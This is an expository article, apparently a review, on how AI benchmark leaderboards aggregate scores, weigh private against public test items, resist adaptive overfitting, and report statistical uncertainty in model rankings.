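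They tested seven benchmarks of the first kind. GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and the Open LLM Leaderboard test language models, MTEB tests numerical representations of text, and VTAB tests vision models. Of the eleven win-rate benchmarks, one covers programming, three come from HELM, and seven come from HEIM, a related project on image generators. For comparison, they built one artificial benchmark by copying a single task 100 times and another by assigning scores at random.

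| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates, for which Zhang and Hardt had to estimate some missing results. No existing benchmark did clearly better than a straight line between the two artificial extremes. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 54% of pairs were reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.08, so the disturbed ranking was almost uncorrelated with the original.

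These are worst cases, and the word "irrelevant" understates the changes. The search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly deletes the task. When at least half the answers on every task were left intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, though one model still moved 45% of the maximum distance. Zhang and Hardt also used only that leaderboard's top 100 models out of thousands. The order of models that close in ability is likely to vary more from task to task, which would raise both measures.

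The trade-off between diversity and stability is partly a matter of logic. A benchmark made of copies of one task ranks models in a perfectly stable order, because reweighting cannot change an order on which all components agree, but it is no more informative than a single test. A benchmark designer who adds different components to cover more abilities should therefore expect a less stable order, and stability alone is weak evidence that a composite is good.

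This finding is compatible with the evidence for a common ability. Zhang and Hardt later worked with Dominguez-Olmedo on train-before-test, which made benchmarks agree by preparing every model equally. Both studies imply that the aggregation rule matters a great deal only where components disagree.

### Other voting rules on existing leaderboards

*Vote'n'Rank* applies eight voting rules to published leaderboards without rerunning any model, so any change in ranking comes from how the scores are combined. One of the leaderboards was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with results for 30 systems, including a human baseline. The human baseline ranked 15th by average score, and many researchers took results like this to mean that GLUE was saturated.

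| Rule | What counts | Place of the human baseline on GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Mean over all tasks | 15th |
| Borda | Rivals beaten on each task | Below 7th |
| Minimax | Size of the worst head-to-head defeat | Joint 5th |
| Copeland | Head-to-head wins minus defeats | Joint 4th |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 2nd |
| Plurality | First places only | 2nd |

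The humans ranked first on a few tasks, so they gained most from rules that reward first places. The other three rules are mainly for picking a winner. Condorcet requires a system to beat every other system head to head, Baldwin repeatedly eliminates the system with the lowest Borda score, and Threshold favours the system with the fewest last places.

The leader on GLUE was much more stable than the human baseline, since the system with the highest average also ranked first under all five alternative rules in the table. But on SuperGLUE, a harder successor with 22 systems, humans ranked first under Copeland, Plurality and Dowdall and tied for first under Minimax, while the Condorcet rule produced no winner. For each of ten of the 22 systems, Rofin and colleagues found task weights under which no other system beat it head to head.

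Rofin and colleagues also tested independence directly. They started with two random systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. Over 50 trials on GLUE, this happened about eight times per trial under Borda, nine under Dowdall and three under Copeland, but never with the average score. Copeland and Minimax can also compare systems with missing results, using only the tasks for which both have scores. When the researchers deleted scores at random, the Copeland order of the top seven changed least on GLUE and SuperGLUE, but it had no advantage over averaging on VALUE, a video benchmark. They filled the gaps with median scores before averaging, and a better way of filling them might have narrowed the difference.

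The rules disagree partly because they were designed for different purposes. Plurality left 25 GLUE systems tied because most systems don't come first on any task, so it is a poor way to order a whole leaderboard. The human baseline is also an extreme case, because its strengths are quite unlike those of the language models ranked near it. Two models with similar strengths would probably change places less from one rule to another.

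The ranking also depends on what counts as a voter. In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues compared seven models on performance, computing cost and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance. Under a plain Borda count, smaller and cheaper models gained because each task had four measures of cost, which gave cost the most votes. DistilBERT came first when each group of measures had a fixed weight, and ALBERT came first when the models were ranked within each group and the three rankings were combined. Rofin and colleagues concede that there is no correct ranking to judge the rules against. Critics of composites can take this as support, because the choice of rule then depends on the compiler's purposes.

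### Results with a single peak

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real results may never include the combinations that cause problems. *Beyond Arrow* builds on a result the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Voters' preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the candidates along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it on either side. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority never produces a cycle and meets Arrow's other conditions.

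For example, models might be ordered by size. A speed measure would rank the smallest model first and an accuracy measure the largest, with results getting steadily worse further from that end. The condition fails if any measure ranks both the smallest and largest models above those in the middle.

*Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, treats measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters within each dataset, whereas Zhang and Hardt treat whole tasks as voters. The paper combines 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures on MMLU, giving 3,486 settings, and checks whether the rankings are single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

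| Data | How often the condition held |
|---|---|
| MMLU, all settings | 1,426 of 3,486 (40.9%) |
| MMLU, accuracy measures only | 411 of 415 (99.0%) |
| MMLU, with at least one measure of speed or length | 1,015 of 3,071 (33.1%) |
| PMLB, conventional classifiers on 63 datasets | 7 of 63 datasets |
| OpenML, conventional classifiers on 80 datasets | 0 of 80 datasets |

The 99% is weak evidence partly because the four accuracy measures are nearly duplicates, differing only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one. The condition is also easier to meet with few models, and 78 of the 83 model sets had only three to five. With three measures, the rankings for a single subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models, 59% for five and 23% for nine. Even so, random rankings of nine models would almost never be single-peaked, so chance does not explain the 23%.

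Pairwise majority can work without this condition. On OpenML it gave a consistent ranking for 40 of the 80 datasets, and on 21 others a single model beat all its rivals. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for a full ranking first, then for such a winner, and publishing a shortlist if neither exists. This is a sound reply to the claim that consistent aggregation is impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that the rule determines the order, because a consistent majority ranking can still differ from the order by average score.

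In one of their own examples, on questions about human ageing, the rankings of three models are single-peaked, and pairwise majority puts the most accurate model, a GPT-4 version at 85.7%, in last place. GPT-3.5, at 76.2%, beats it because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are on average about a hundredth of a byte shorter. Pairwise majority gives that difference in length the same weight as the gap of more than nine points in accuracy.

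The study also does not show whether the components of a typical composite would pass the test. Its voters were measures of the same answers, and scores on coding, science and office work may agree less closely.

### HELM's change of rule

HELM first ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used measures on different scales, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 its HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to the mean score, because win rates depended on which models were being compared and were sensitive to small differences in scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a later HELM leaderboard, also reports its leading models by mean score. The project has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

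The mean win rate has one advantage that HELM's list of reasons for switching does not include. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place, assuming that the model gets a perfect score on each task it is trained on.

| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects and 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks and 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
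| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The figures are medians over all the models. A developer who cheats under a mean score can concentrate on the tasks where the model has the most to gain, and a few very large gains may be enough. A win rate limits the gain on each task to passing every model ranked ahead, so the developer has to cheat on almost every task.

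But the median model is far from first place, and the developers with the most reason to cheat are those whose models are already close to it. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would take about 1% of models to the top under the mean score and 0.5% under the mean win rate, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The advantage is therefore least certain at the top of the ranking.

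## The dispute over private in-house items and public imported ones

The number of tasks a developer would have to train on to win matters only if the developer can obtain them. Many compilers therefore keep items private, and critics object that nobody else can then check the ranking. Keeping items private is a separate decision from writing them in-house. Other groups wrote the items that carry half of the private weight in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index also had one public in-house test, AA-LCR, which covers long documents, until Artificial Analysis removed it in October 2026.

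### What compilers withhold

Artificial Analysis wrote in September 2026 that it was giving private material more weight because this "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations". Private material made up 20% of the index in version 4.1. Its share rose to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 later in September, and 60% in version 5.0 in October. Of this 40-point increase, 18 points came from in-house items, through the addition of AA-Briefcase and a larger weight for AA-Omniscience, and 22 came from tests by Zapier, Cognition and the CritPt team.

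What the public cannot see differs from test to test, according to the company's announcements and methodology.

| Component | What the public cannot see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | The test set of 91 tasks | An example set, AA-Briefcase-Lite |
| AA-Omniscience | The private question set | A public subset with similar average results |
| AutomationBench-AA | A held-out split of 657 tasks | 600 other tasks |
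| FrontierCode 2.0 | The tasks and the tests that grade them | The kind of open-source program the tasks start from |
| CritPt | The solutions and, since October, which 40 of the 70 problems count | The method of choosing the 40 |

Some of these arrangements protect better than others. If a tester withholds only the solutions, a developer can still work out answers to the questions and train a model on those answers. FrontierCode's tasks come from real open-source projects, so an agent may find the solution online. Artificial Analysis gives an attempt zero if a scanner detects that the agent looked up the solution.

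Private items are also common in safety testing, where a developer could train a model to refuse a list of published prompts without making it refuse similar ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results from the security company Gray Swan, uses 17 benchmarks that the company's researchers write and keep private. The company collects the attacks for its tests through public contests, so outsiders contribute material even though they cannot see the finished benchmarks.

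Scale AI's *Fortress* mixes public and private items. The company has published 500 of its more than 1,010 prompts, in which experts try to get help with weapons, terrorism or crime. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public evaluations, including a version of Fortress, with one in-house evaluation. Artificial Analysis thus relies mainly on public tests for safety while moving most of its capability index to private ones.

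### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot repeat a run on private items or check the answer keys for errors, and a few wrong keys can change a close ranking. In the two-model example, Model A has 740 of the 1,000 pooled items correct and Model B has 736. Suppose five of the 400 in-house items have wrong keys, B answered all five correctly but was marked wrong, and A earns no credit on them under either key. Correcting those five keys, 1.25% of the in-house total, raises B to 741 and puts it ahead.

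The choice of items can matter as much as the answer keys. The CritPt subset leaves out the 30 problems that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. This cannot change the order of those seven, since each loses the same 30 perfect scores, but it can raise other models relative to them. For example, one of the seven might solve 18 of the remaining 40 problems, while a model outside the seven solves 20 of those 40 and 20 of the excluded 30. The first model would lead by 69% to 57% on all 70 problems, but the second would lead by 50% to 45% on the subset. Artificial Analysis also reports results on all 70 problems, so readers can compare the two rankings, but they cannot see which problems were left out.

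It is also hard to know who has seen a private item. To test a closed model, the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's service. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarking, warns that researchers may have leaked test sets to closed models this way and that developers could train on them. In its safety tests, Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally, so only the developers of closed models receive the prompts. Questions without answers are less useful, but a developer could keep them and have experts solve them.

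Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, accept that private evaluations may reduce contamination but argue that these evaluations create two other risks. One is a conflict of interest, because companies that curate private tests may have AI developers as clients. The other is bias, because a curator's expert annotators have their own preferences, which will favour models trained on data from the same curator.

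Some compilers have business ties to the developers whose models they rank. Artificial Analysis developed the risk taxonomy behind its safety index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and it ranks Nvidia's models on its Intelligence Index. These ties are not evidence of biased scores, but a sceptic can check a public test by rerunning it and has to trust the compiler on a private one.

Writing test items in-house causes other problems, whether or not the items are private. The 91 tasks of AA-Briefcase, which make up 15% of the index, come from only four invented business projects. Tasks within a project share files and context, so an odd assumption in one project could affect many tasks at once. To guard against one kind of grading bias, Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google so that no single model family grades all the work, although all three companies also have models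 in the ranking. Scale AI took a similar precaution by having its experts develop prompts against a balanced set of leading models.

Some safety researchers emphasise openness. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models on five safety benchmarks and argued that public reporting of standardised results is vital for understanding the risks.

### Errors in public and private sets

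Outsiders have found faults in public tests. For example, Artificial Analysis found that some Microsoft Office files in GDPval, a set of office tasks that OpenAI published, had missing or malformed parts that stopped LibreOffice from opening them. It repaired the files and described the changes, which it could do only because OpenAI had released the files.

Other public tests have improved with help from a wider community. Terminal-Bench 2.1 kept its predecessor's 89 tasks but fixed faults in their instructions and software environments. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned version of the original exam questions, made with input from research communities. The software company Sierra corrected grading errors in τ³-Banking, a test of customer-service agents, and Artificial Analysis adopted the new version in August 2026.

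The owners of private sets find errors too. AA-Omniscience entered the index in January 2026 with 6,000 questions, of which Artificial Analysis had published 600. In October, the company replaced it with a 3,000-question version. It removed the published and saturated questions, added new ones and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. The faulty questions had counted towards the ranking for about nine months. Scores on the test's own scale fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. Because all the changes came at once, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from correcting errors or which models the errors had favoured.

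These cases show that public access helps people find and repair errors. They do not show that public sets contain fewer errors, because nobody has independently checked the private sets in the same way.

### How a hidden test wears out

A private test set can lose its value even if nobody leaks an item. Each published score contains a little information about the hidden items, so a developer who keeps adjusting models in response to the scores can fit them to the test without seeing the items.

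The simplest form of this is choosing the luckiest of several versions. Suppose the developer of Model A makes ten versions that would all get 50% on an unlimited supply of in-house items. On a set of 400 items, the standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 53.8% on average. If A's imported score stays at 90%, averaging by source gives that version 71.9, ahead of B's 71. It would drop back to about 50% on new in-house items. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

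A compiler can limit this effect with a larger test, and the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions. That number can be much higher when developers use earlier scores to design later models. Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits what developers learn by publishing a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a clear margin. It needs about as many items as if developers had ignored all earlier scores.

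Some evidence from practice is reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. It also cites work that collected new images for well-known vision tests, where accuracy changed but the models' relative progress mostly remained. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers respond mainly to convincing improvements over the current best, so they behave as if the Ladder were in place.

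### When users choose the weights

Allouah and Duchi argue that this explanation weakens when there are many ways to be best. In their setting, an evaluator keeps a hidden random sample of n items for each component. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user requests a set of weights, and both can react to everything published so far. The evaluator then reports only the estimated score of the best model to date under those weights. The test remains valid only if every reported score lies, with high probability, within a fixed margin of the true one.

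The main result is how large n must be in the worst case after k submissions, when users may choose any weights that are not negative and add up to 1:

- If the number of components is fixed, n grows in proportion to log k.
- If the number of components is at least a constant times log k, n grows in proportion to √k.

Between these two cases, the amount of hidden data required, n, rises exponentially with the number of components. Increasing the number of submissions, k, from 100 to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. Answering arbitrary questions about the hidden data also requires n to grow with √k, so in that case the evaluator gains nothing by reporting only the best score. The √k requirement applies even if the evaluator names the approximate winner and publishes no score. If the compiler fixes one set of weights, n grows with log k regardless of the number of components.

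In the two-model example, suppose that B is already on the leaderboard when A arrives. If the two sources have equal weights, A does not beat B, and a leaderboard that publishes only new records reveals nothing about A. If users can choose the weights, A is best whenever the imported items get more than 57% of the weight, so the leaderboard has to reveal something about A's score. With more components, many more models can each be best under some set of weights.

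Users can recompute a composite ranking with their own weights only if the compiler publishes the component scores. Publishing them makes the ranking easier to examine but can shorten the time its hidden items remain useful.

Allouah and Duchi tried this attack on stored results from four real benchmarks. They took two models with different strengths and built thousands of systems that sent each question to one or the other at random. By luck, some of these systems sent slightly more questions to the model that answered correctly. The attacker kept the promising systems and built a final one that followed their majority vote on each question, combining their small lucky gains.

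The attack ran under two kinds of feedback. With the richer kind, the attacker saw a system's component scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every component. With the other, the attacker saw only new records in the overall average. A false winner is a final system that ranks first on the reused items but not on a held-out set.

| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, component scores | False winners, overall records only |
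|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |

No final system ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. This is strong evidence that a determined attacker could rank first on a hidden test, but much weaker evidence about existing rankings. A compiler that runs each released model itself would never accept 32,768 submissions, and developers have better ways to improve a model than random switching. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

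As a partial remedy, they also tested withholding any result that did not improve on earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut false winners from 93.2% to 66.8% with component scores, and from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall records only. Larger margins reduced them further but can also hide real improvements.

### Mixed designs

Several compilers publish a sample of their test items and keep the rest private. ITBench-AA, a separate Artificial Analysis test of how well models diagnose computer failures, averages results over 40 public tasks and 19 private ones that the ITBench team shared with the company. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis adjusted the public subset so that accuracy and hallucination rates match those on the private set. An outsider's score on the public subset should therefore be close to the official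 score, unlike on AutomationBench, where the private tasks are harder.

A mixed design is most useful when the compiler publishes separate scores for the two parts, because a model that does much better on the public part may have trained on it. Scale AI combines both parts into one risk score per model, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.96 and DeepSeek-R1 74.39. *FORTRESS* (2025), which introduced the test, reports 14.09 and 78.05 for the same models. Both models came out before the prompts did, so their scores are not evidence of whether developers of later models trained on the public half.

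A public sample is also weak evidence about errors in the private remainder, because the compiler may have checked the sample more carefully. An independent auditor with access to the whole set could check items chosen at random. If 100 such items contain no wrong key, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the keys are wrong. *TRUCE* calls for this kind of access, so that an auditor can check a benchmark's quality while it stays hidden from the models.

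A third party can also hold the answer key. Artificial Analysis runs models on CritPt but sends their responses to the test's official grading server, so different organisations rank and mark the models. This arrangement also allowed the CritPt team to improve the grading in November without publishing the solutions, but nobody else can check the team's marking.

Another option is to replace items on a schedule. LiveBench, a test for language models, refreshes its questions regularly, so what developers learned about the old ones soon stops being useful. Allouah and Duchi attacked a single fixed snapshot of LiveBench and did not test this protection. The drawback is that old and new scores come from different items. For this reason, Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not directly comparable.

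A compiler can also keep items secret until the test is over and then release them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that existing formats leave gaps where a claim needs high assurance, and that model evaluation needs a sealed exam. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly school contest, comes close to this because its questions stay secret until students sit the exam and then become public. Artificial Analysis added the 2025 questions to its index in August of that year, about six months after the exam, and used them until January 2026, so newer models could have trained on them. Releasing the items lets outsiders rerun the test and check its answers, but the secrecy protects only the ranking of models finished before the release.

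## How far the order moves when the tests are run again

Outsiders can rerun a test once its items are published, but they seldom get exactly the same scores. Part of the difference is chance, and part comes from the first tester's choices, such as prompt wording. A repeat run with the same items, code and settings reveals only some of these causes.

| Source of movement | Does a repeat run reveal it? | Another way to measure it |
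|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words in answers | Yes | – |
| Servers that answer the same request differently | Yes, for the same provider | Use another provider |
| Choice of items | No | Resample the items or write new ones |
| Prompt wording | No | Re-implementation |
| Answer extraction | No | Re-implementation |
| Agent software, time and memory limits | No | Re-implementation |
| Grading model | Only its inconsistency | Re-implementation with another grader |

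A re-implementation also uses the same items, so neither kind of rerun shows whether different items would have produced the same order. Statisticians use the models' answers to the existing items to estimate whether they would have.

### Chance in the answers

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real open-source software. They tested three models with two kinds of agent software, each at two temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. One agent built on Qwen3-32B scored 21.4% in its worst run and 26.4% in its best.

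At temperature 0 a model should always pick the most likely next word, but the scores still varied about as much as at higher temperatures. Servers process many requests together, and differences in how they are grouped or in the hardware can slightly change the rounding in a model's calculations. A small difference early in an agent's work can then lead to a different solution. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

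Averaging several runs reduces this kind of luck. If a single run has a standard deviation of σ and one model is truly δ points better than another, the number of runs that each model needs is about

Runs = 2 × (2.8σ / δ)²

With that many runs, a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For σ = 1.5 points, the formula gives 9 runs for a true gain of 2 points and 36 for a gain of 1 point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two figures from a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified. Few compilers run tests that often. Artificial Analysis runs four of its index's nine components only once, and those four carry 45% of the weight.

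### The standard error of a score

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the test. Its standard error is the typical distance between the score and what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For one run of N items marked right or wrong, with a share p correct, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

A score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 items and 1.6 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

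This figure includes both the luck in the items and the luck in the answers. If a tester runs N items K times each, the two parts separate:

SE² = variance between items / N + variance within items / (N × K)

More runs reduce only the second part, luck in the answers. For example, in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Mistral's Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% with the simpler agent software. The first formula gives a single run a standard error of 2.2 points, while the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Luck in the answers therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance, and even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of about 1.9 points. For the Qwen3-32B agent, luck accounts for about half of the variance.

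The small test sets matter most in the Artificial Analysis index. CritPt is scored on only 40 physics problems, so the choice of problems can give a model's CritPt score a standard error of up to 7.9 points. At CritPt's 10% weight, that is up to 0.8 points on the index. If the items in each component are a random sample, the seven components other than AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience together give the index a standard error of at most 1.5 points. Averaging across components reduces the error, but not enough to make a one-point lead reliable.

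### The standard error of a lead

A ranking depends on differences between models. If two models took separate tests, the variances of their scores would simply add up. In the two-model example, Model A leads Model B by 74.0 to 73.6 when the compiler pools the 600 imported and 400 in-house items. With that mix fixed, each model's scores on the two sources give the variance of its number of correct answers:

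A: 600 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 154.0

B: 600 × 0.84 × 0.16 + 400 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 178.1

The sum is 332.1, and its square root is 18.2 answers, or 1.8 points on a test of 1,000 items. A's lead of 0.4 points is less than a quarter of that. Even if A really is 0.4 points better, B would lead on about four in ten new tests of the same size and kind. Averaging by source also leaves the order uncertain, because it gives B a lead of 1 point with a standard error of 2.0.

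Both models answered the same items, however, so a paired comparison is possible. It uses the difference between the two models on each item. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the variance of that difference as

σ²(difference) = σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' results, and dividing by N and taking the square root gives the standard error. Models tend to get the same items wrong, so ρ is usually positive and the standard error is smaller than in the unpaired calculation. Items that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the gap, so the standard error in the example is roughly √d/1,000, where d is the number of items that only one model gets right.

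| Items that only one of the two models gets right | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|
| 337, the expected number if their errors are unrelated | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 1.4 points |
| 68, the fewest that their scores allow | 0.8 points |

Even in the last case the standard error is twice the lead, so pairing can't determine which model is better.

Pairing does help with larger gaps. In 40 comparisons from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. But many gaps are still too small to count as resolved, which Kotawala defines as at least 2.8 standard errors, the same threshold as in the formula for the number of runs. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten fell short, and six did after Kotawala allowed for similarities among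 questions on the same subject. A gap that falls short means that the test is too small to separate the two models reliably, not that they are equal. By this standard, separating the models in the two-model example would take about 96,000 items if the models disagreed on a fifth of the items.

### How many models could be first

The top score on a leaderboard is more likely than other scores to be inflated by luck, because luck helps a model reach the top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate its size in *SOTA or Luck?* with a bootstrap, which treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all similar tasks. They draw tasks at random, allowing repeats, rank the models on that sample, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full test. They repeat this 5,000 times and scale the average excess to the size of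 the full test.

Each bootstrap sample is smaller than the full test, with about 270 tasks for a test of 500. The ordinary bootstrap, which uses full-sized samples, can fail when models are nearly tied because it treats small accidental gaps between them as real. Smaller samples are noisier, so those gaps affect the ranking less.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Estimated inflation of the top score | Models in the leading tier |
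|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 points | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 points | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 points | 5 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 points | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 points | 1 |

A tier is a group of models whose plausible ranks overlap. A model's plausible ranks cover at least 80% of the bootstrap samples. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks in the study had several models in the leading tier. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier grows from 13 models to 29 if the plausible ranks must cover 99% of the samples. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

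To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, which is good evidence that leading scores are too high. The method covers only the choice of tasks. It takes each model's recorded answers as given, so chance variation in those answers and the choice of agent software could add further movement.

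*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how often the reported winner is truly the best model. It uses data calibrated to the second Open LLM Leaderboard, in which the true order of the models is known. When the prompts were resampled, the reported winner was truly the best in 0% to 58% of cases. A confidence interval for each model's score doesn't solve this problem, because each interval covers a single model and ranking one first requires comparing it with all the others.

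The paper's remedy is to report a set of plausible winners, using a method called multiple comparisons with the best. The method resamples the prompts for all models together, which keeps the comparison paired, and calculates how large a gap chance could produce across all the comparisons at once. Any model within that margin of the top stays in the set. The sets contained the true best model at least 95% of the time, but they held 8 to 35 models. In the two-model example, the set would contain both A and B.

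These results are strong evidence against treating a narrow first place as settled, but weaker evidence that the reported winner is a poor choice, because a model counts as a wrong winner even if the true best is only a hundredth of a point ahead. Gaps that small are likely to be common when a leaderboard has many similar models.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the range of places that a model could plausibly hold. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build these intervals from paired tests between every two models. For example, in a ranking of 15 models, a model that is significantly worse than three others and significantly better than seven has a place between fourth and eighth. The method uses a stricter threshold for each test to account for the number of comparisons.

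They applied it to MMLU with 15 models, 100 questions for each of the 57 subjects, and 100 wordings of the prompt. The width of the intervals depended on what they treated as the random sample.

- With every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation, the test clearly separated all the models.
- With the 100 prompts as the sample, the result was much the same.
- With the 57 subjects as the sample, intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth from the top.

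The smaller number of subjects does not explain the difference, because using only 57 prompts gave results consistent with those for all 100. The order of these models therefore depends more on which subjects are in the exam than on how the prompt is worded. The first analysis looks precise because it covers only this set of questions and prompts, so it is a poor guide to the order on a new exam.

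*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, June 2026) extends the method to predict a model's rank on a new task. The extended method computes a rank interval for each task, then sorts the lower ends and the upper ends separately. With 47 MMLU subjects, the predicted interval runs from the 12th lower end to the 36th upper end. The method is conformal, so its guarantee requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the old ones, but it does not assume any particular shape for the scores.

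The researchers held back ten subjects to test the predictions. Llama 3 70B Instruct kept a stable rank, while the ranks of the other models varied with the subject. On abstract algebra, the test could not distinguish any of the models. The rank intervals had a guaranteed coverage of only 45%, so they describe a model's typical range of ranks and leave out many plausible ones. Guaranteeing higher coverage would make them wider.

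The method assumes that new tasks are random draws from the same source as the existing ones. This is reasonable for another MMLU subject, but much less so for a composite, whose compiler chooses components deliberately and may combine an office-work test with a physics test. The method also needs results for every model on every task.

The ends of a ranking are often more stable than the middle. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) resampled the prompts in its comparison of eight models. The last-ranked model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but four models in the middle each kept their place in only 27% to 48%.

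### Prompts and answer extraction

Adding items makes a score more precise only for the setup that produced it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variance from the choice of prompt, grader and temperature does not shrink as the number of items grows. If another reasonable prompt would change the gap between two models by 2 points, it would still do so with 100,000 items. The usual confidence intervals leave out this variance, so they are too narrow.

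Answer extraction caused a dispute in 2023, when users noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face found that three programs ran the same questions differently. One compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, another checked which letter the model wrote, and a third compared the probabilities of the full answers. The programs also ranked some models in different orders. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to multiple-choice tests, such as reordering the options, could move a model by up to eight places.

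A study from May 2026 tested whether such choices also affect comparisons of safety. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B on five benchmarks related to alignment. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen for recognising implicit hate, and XSTest for needless refusals. The researchers varied four things:

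- the prompt, with four templates
- the randomness of the answers, with three settings
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (0, 3 or 5)
- the scoring, either from the text that the model wrote or from the probabilities of the possible answers.

Not every combination is possible, because scoring by probability involves no random answers. This left 48 setups for each of four benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs, which can only be scored by probability, for a total of 612 cells across three models. For each pair of models, the flip rate is the share of setups in which the pair appears in the less common order. It is 0 if the order is the same in every setup and 50% if the setups split evenly.

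| Benchmark | Setups | Highest flip rate of any pair | The same, scoring written text only | Orders of the three models that occurred, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 36.1% | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 25.0% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 36.1% | 5 |
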